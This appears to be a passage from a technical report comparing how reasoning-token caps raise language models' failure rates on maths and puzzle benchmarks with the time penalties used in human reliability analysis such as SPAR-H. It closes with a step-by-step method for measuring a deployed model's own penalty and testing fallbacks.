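| Forced answer, 500 tokens | 1.5-billion-parameter model, AIME | Not known | 59.0% → 97.9% | 1.7 | 32 |
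| The same, after training with the limit | 1.5-billion-parameter model, AIME | Not known | 65.0% → 86.5% | 1.3 | 3.5 |
| Early exit (DEER) | Five models, maths and science | Varies | 24.3% → 30.3% | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| 10 tool calls | Gemini 2.5 Pro, web search | 0.70 | 87.4% → 89.7% | 1.03 | 1.3 |

The MATH-500 series from Sukthanker and Cameron has the clearest baseline among the forced answers. Its odds ratio falls from 3.2 at 1,000 tokens to 2.7 at 2,000, 2.0 at 4,000 and 1.5 at 8,000, with no abrupt change at any of these budgets.

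The two AIME rows show why the failure ratio alone can mislead. Before the model is trained with the limit, the failure ratio is only 1.7, even though the model has lost nearly all its correct answers. The odds ratio of 32 reflects that loss. Training with the limit lowers the odds ratio to 3.5.

The Phi-4 models have the smallest budget ratios and two of the mildest penalties. They check their work repeatedly and the marking is lenient, so their average length greatly overstates the number of tokens they needed.

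### Why a fixed cap costs more than a proportional cut

A fixed cap leaves many chains without an answer, whereas a proportional cut with a forced answer mostly removes surplus text.

Two results from Qwen3-8B on GSM8K separate the effect of a missing answer from that of shortened reasoning, because both allow 256 tokens of reasoning. Accuracy is 18.0% under a hard cap and 67.6% when the software passes the unfinished chain to no-thinking mode for an answer. The odds of error are 61 times those of the 2,048-token baseline in the first case and 6.5 times in the second. Most of the extra penalty at this budget therefore came from the missing answer, although the second pass could have added a little reasoning.

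We need a baseline failure rate to convert the results of Han and colleagues' proportional cuts to odds. For the next table, we assume that the model fails on 10% of problems with its full chain, and that no wrong answer becomes right after the cut.

| Part of the chain kept | Correct answers kept | Failure rate | Failure ratio | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three quarters | 90% | 19% | 1.9 | 2.1 |
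| Half | 75% | 33% | 3.3 | 4.3 |
| One quarter | 50% | 55% | 5.5 | 11 |

The first row overstates the penalty, since more than 90% of the correct answers survived and some wrong ones became right. The model's odds ratio reached about ten only when it had lost three quarters of its chain. Qwen3-8B reached the same penalty under a hard cap at 0.69 of its average length.

However, the result depends heavily on the baseline. If A is the original accuracy and r the share of correct answers that survive, then:

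odds ratio = (1 − A × r) ÷ (r × (1 − A))

For r = 0.9, this gives an odds ratio of 2.1 when the model normally fails on 10% of problems, and 12 when it normally fails on 1%, as SPAR-H assumes for diagnosis. In the second case, losing a tenth of the correct answers would raise the failure rate from 1% to 10.9%, which is more than the human penalty for barely adequate time. A cut that seems almost harmless on a maths benchmark could be serious in a job where the model is usually right.

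### Three meanings of "tokens required"

The budget ratios above use the average chain length over a whole test, which is the easiest to measure. That figure averages over hundreds of tasks, whereas SPAR-H averages over operators doing one task. The nearest counterpart to SPAR-H's average would be the average length of many chains on the same problem. Han and colleagues collected such data by sampling 500 answers to a single maths problem from their 7-billion-parameter model. Answers shorter than 1,000 tokens were extremely rare, so a 1,000-token cap would have interrupted almost every attempt.

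Calculating the budget ratio from each problem's own chain length avoids mixing short problems with long ones. With a cap of 512 tokens, a 400-token chain has a ratio of 1.28 and a 2,000-token chain has a ratio of 0.26. However, a problem does not always require its full chain length, since the marking software found correct answers in 31.8% of Qwen3-8B's unfinished chains at this cap.

For the shortest sufficient prefix (a problem's token complexity), Nie and colleagues give a coarse version on GSM8K, using the smallest of three caps at which Qwen3-8B got each problem right:

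| Smallest successful cap | Problems |
|---|---|
| 128 tokens | 155 |
| 256 tokens | 340 |
| 512 tokens | 405 |
| None of these | 419 |

The label "impossible" for the last group is accurate only for caps up to 512 tokens. With 2,048 tokens, the model failed on about 91 problems, so it must have solved at least 328 of the 419 in that group.

This measure comes closest to what a task needs, but it cannot be used to estimate how large the penalty is. The analyst sets the requirement at the point where failures stop, so a ratio below 1 means failure by definition. The measure also assumes that a right answer stays right when the cap is raised. Of the 900 problems in the table that the model solved at one cap or another, it solved only 860 with 512 tokens.

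The average length over repeated runs on similar problems is probably the most useful for a forecast. The shortest prefix is better for explaining afterwards why cutting off the reasoning did little harm.

### Keeping difficulty out of the penalty

A model fails hard problems more often with or without a cap, which affects the two ratios differently. For Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, with a cap of 1,024 tokens compared with 2,048:

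| Level | Accuracy at 1,024 | Accuracy at 2,048 | Failure ratio | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | 44.2% | 81.4% | 3.0 | 5.5 |
| 2 | 31.1% | 60.0% | 1.7 | 3.3 |
| 3 | 21.0% | 50.5% | 1.6 | 3.8 |
| 4 | 9.4% | 38.3% | 1.5 | 6.0 |
| 5 (hardest) | 6.7% | 21.6% | 1.2 | 3.8 |
| All | 18.0% | 44.0% | 1.5 | 3.6 |

The smaller cap hardly affects the hardest problems when judged by the failure ratio, but the odds ratio has no clear trend with difficulty. Neither cap is ample, so these figures don't measure the full penalty for a limited budget. The easiest level also has only 43 problems.

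The overall odds ratio is lower than the odds ratio for four of the five levels because odds ratios move towards one when they combine groups with very different failure rates. A single figure for a mixed benchmark can therefore understate the penalty on a typical problem. An analyst can avoid this by measuring the penalty on problems that are as alike as possible.

### Failure rates near 1%

Most token-budget experiments start from failure rates far above those of trained operators. An exception is the object-tracking puzzle that Nie and colleagues used, on which Qwen3-8B failed 0.8% of the time with 2,048 tokens and 42.0% of the time with 512.

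The failure ratio is about 52 and the odds ratio about 90, both far above the human penalty. But the baseline failure rate is based on only two failures in 250 problems. Its 95% confidence interval is about 0.1% to 2.9%, so the failure ratio could be anything from 15 to over 400. The average chain length for this puzzle is also unknown, and 512 tokens may be well below two thirds of it.

Better evidence would require much larger tests. At a failure rate of 0.1%, an experimenter needs about 10,000 trials to see ten failures. Even after 3,000 trials without a failure, the experimenter could conclude only that the rate is probably below 0.1%. The answer key would have to be just as reliable, since errors in 1% of its entries could alone produce a measured failure rate as high as the SPAR-H base rate for diagnosis.

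### Applying HRA factors directly to AI

None of SPAR-H, HUNTER and IDHEAS-ECA has a base error rate for a language model. Even HUNTER's simulated operator stands for a person.

Using the human base rate would give poor estimates of how often the model fails. For Qwen3-8B at 512 tokens, the SPAR-H worksheet for diagnosis would give a failure probability of 0.01 × 10 = 0.1, but the model failed on 43% of problems. Multiplying the model's own odds of failure by ten gives almost exactly the observed rate, though the 256-token cap on the same test would need a factor of 61.

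An analyst could also count the failures caused by the cap twice. If the model's base rate comes from tests run under the same cap as the live system, that rate already includes those failures, and multiplying it by an available-time factor would add them again.

For now, it is safer to borrow SPAR-H's structure by using a base error rate and a separate penalty for too little room to reason, and to measure both numbers on the model being assessed.

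### Measuring a deployed model's own penalty

1. **Define the task and the failure.** Use problems like those the system handles, and group them by difficulty. Mark only what the user would receive. If the application shows nothing when the model runs out of tokens, that is a failure, whatever the unfinished reasoning contains.

2. **Find the natural chain length.** Run each problem several times with a very high limit. Record the mean, the median and the share of runs that still reach the limit. If more than a few per cent do, the mean is too low and the baseline is not ample.

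3. **Measure the base failure rate** in the same runs, with enough problems to see at least ten failures.

4. **Repeat the same problems under smaller budgets**, for example at 1.5, 1, 0.67 and 0.5 times the average length. Keep the prompt and all other settings fixed. A small pilot can help choose the budgets. Nie and colleagues drew 20 random pilots of 50 GSM8K problems each, and these predicted accuracy across the budgets with an average error of about 3.5 percentage points.

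5. **Separate the outcomes.** Count finished and correct, finished and wrong, and unfinished. An unfinished chain calls for more room or a fallback, while more tokens may do nothing for a wrong answer the model reached on its own.

6. **Calculate the odds ratio for each difficulty group**, with a confidence interval. Repeat the runs, even if the model always picks the most likely token. In two runs of one MATH-500 test, Nie and colleagues got different results on 29 of the same 200 problems, and accuracy was 69.5% in one and 60.0% in the other.

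7. **Test a forced answer at the same budgets.** The difference from the hard cap shows how much of the penalty comes from missing answers.

8. **Add a fallback and measure the whole system again.** Software can detect a cut-off without judging the answer, for instance from the "incomplete" status that OpenAI's service returns. It can then retry with more tokens, obtain an answer from the unfinished chain, or pass the case to a person.

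If F is the share of responses that finish, c their accuracy and g the failure rate of the fallback, then the failure rate of the whole system is:

failure rate = F × (1 − c) + (1 − F) × g

The first term is the part that cut-off detection cannot catch. When Qwen3-8B answered GSM8K problems in no-thinking mode with a 256-token cap, 1,171 of its 1,319 responses ended on their own, and 65 of those were wrong. The other 148 reached the cap, and Nie and colleagues sent them to thinking mode with various limits:

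| Fallback limit | Wrong answers it corrected | Right answers it lost | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fallback | – | – | 87.5% |
| 512 tokens | 22 | 37 | 86.4% |
| 1,024 tokens | 53 | 11 | 90.7% |
| 2,048 tokens | 78 | 1 | 93.3% |

The 512-token fallback made the system worse because the second attempt often also ran out of tokens. The problem was more severe for Qwen3.5-27B, which writes longer chains of reasoning. In a test on 200 problems, it passed 80 of them to a 512-token fallback and got only three of those right.

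A retry can also use more tokens than a generous limit would have. Suppose Qwen3-8B starts in thinking mode with a 512-token limit, and the software restarts every unfinished chain with a limit of 2,048. Based on the reported averages, this would use about 1,060 tokens per problem, compared with 744 if the limit had been 2,048 from the start. Continuing the unfinished chains instead of restarting them would avoid most of the extra token use.
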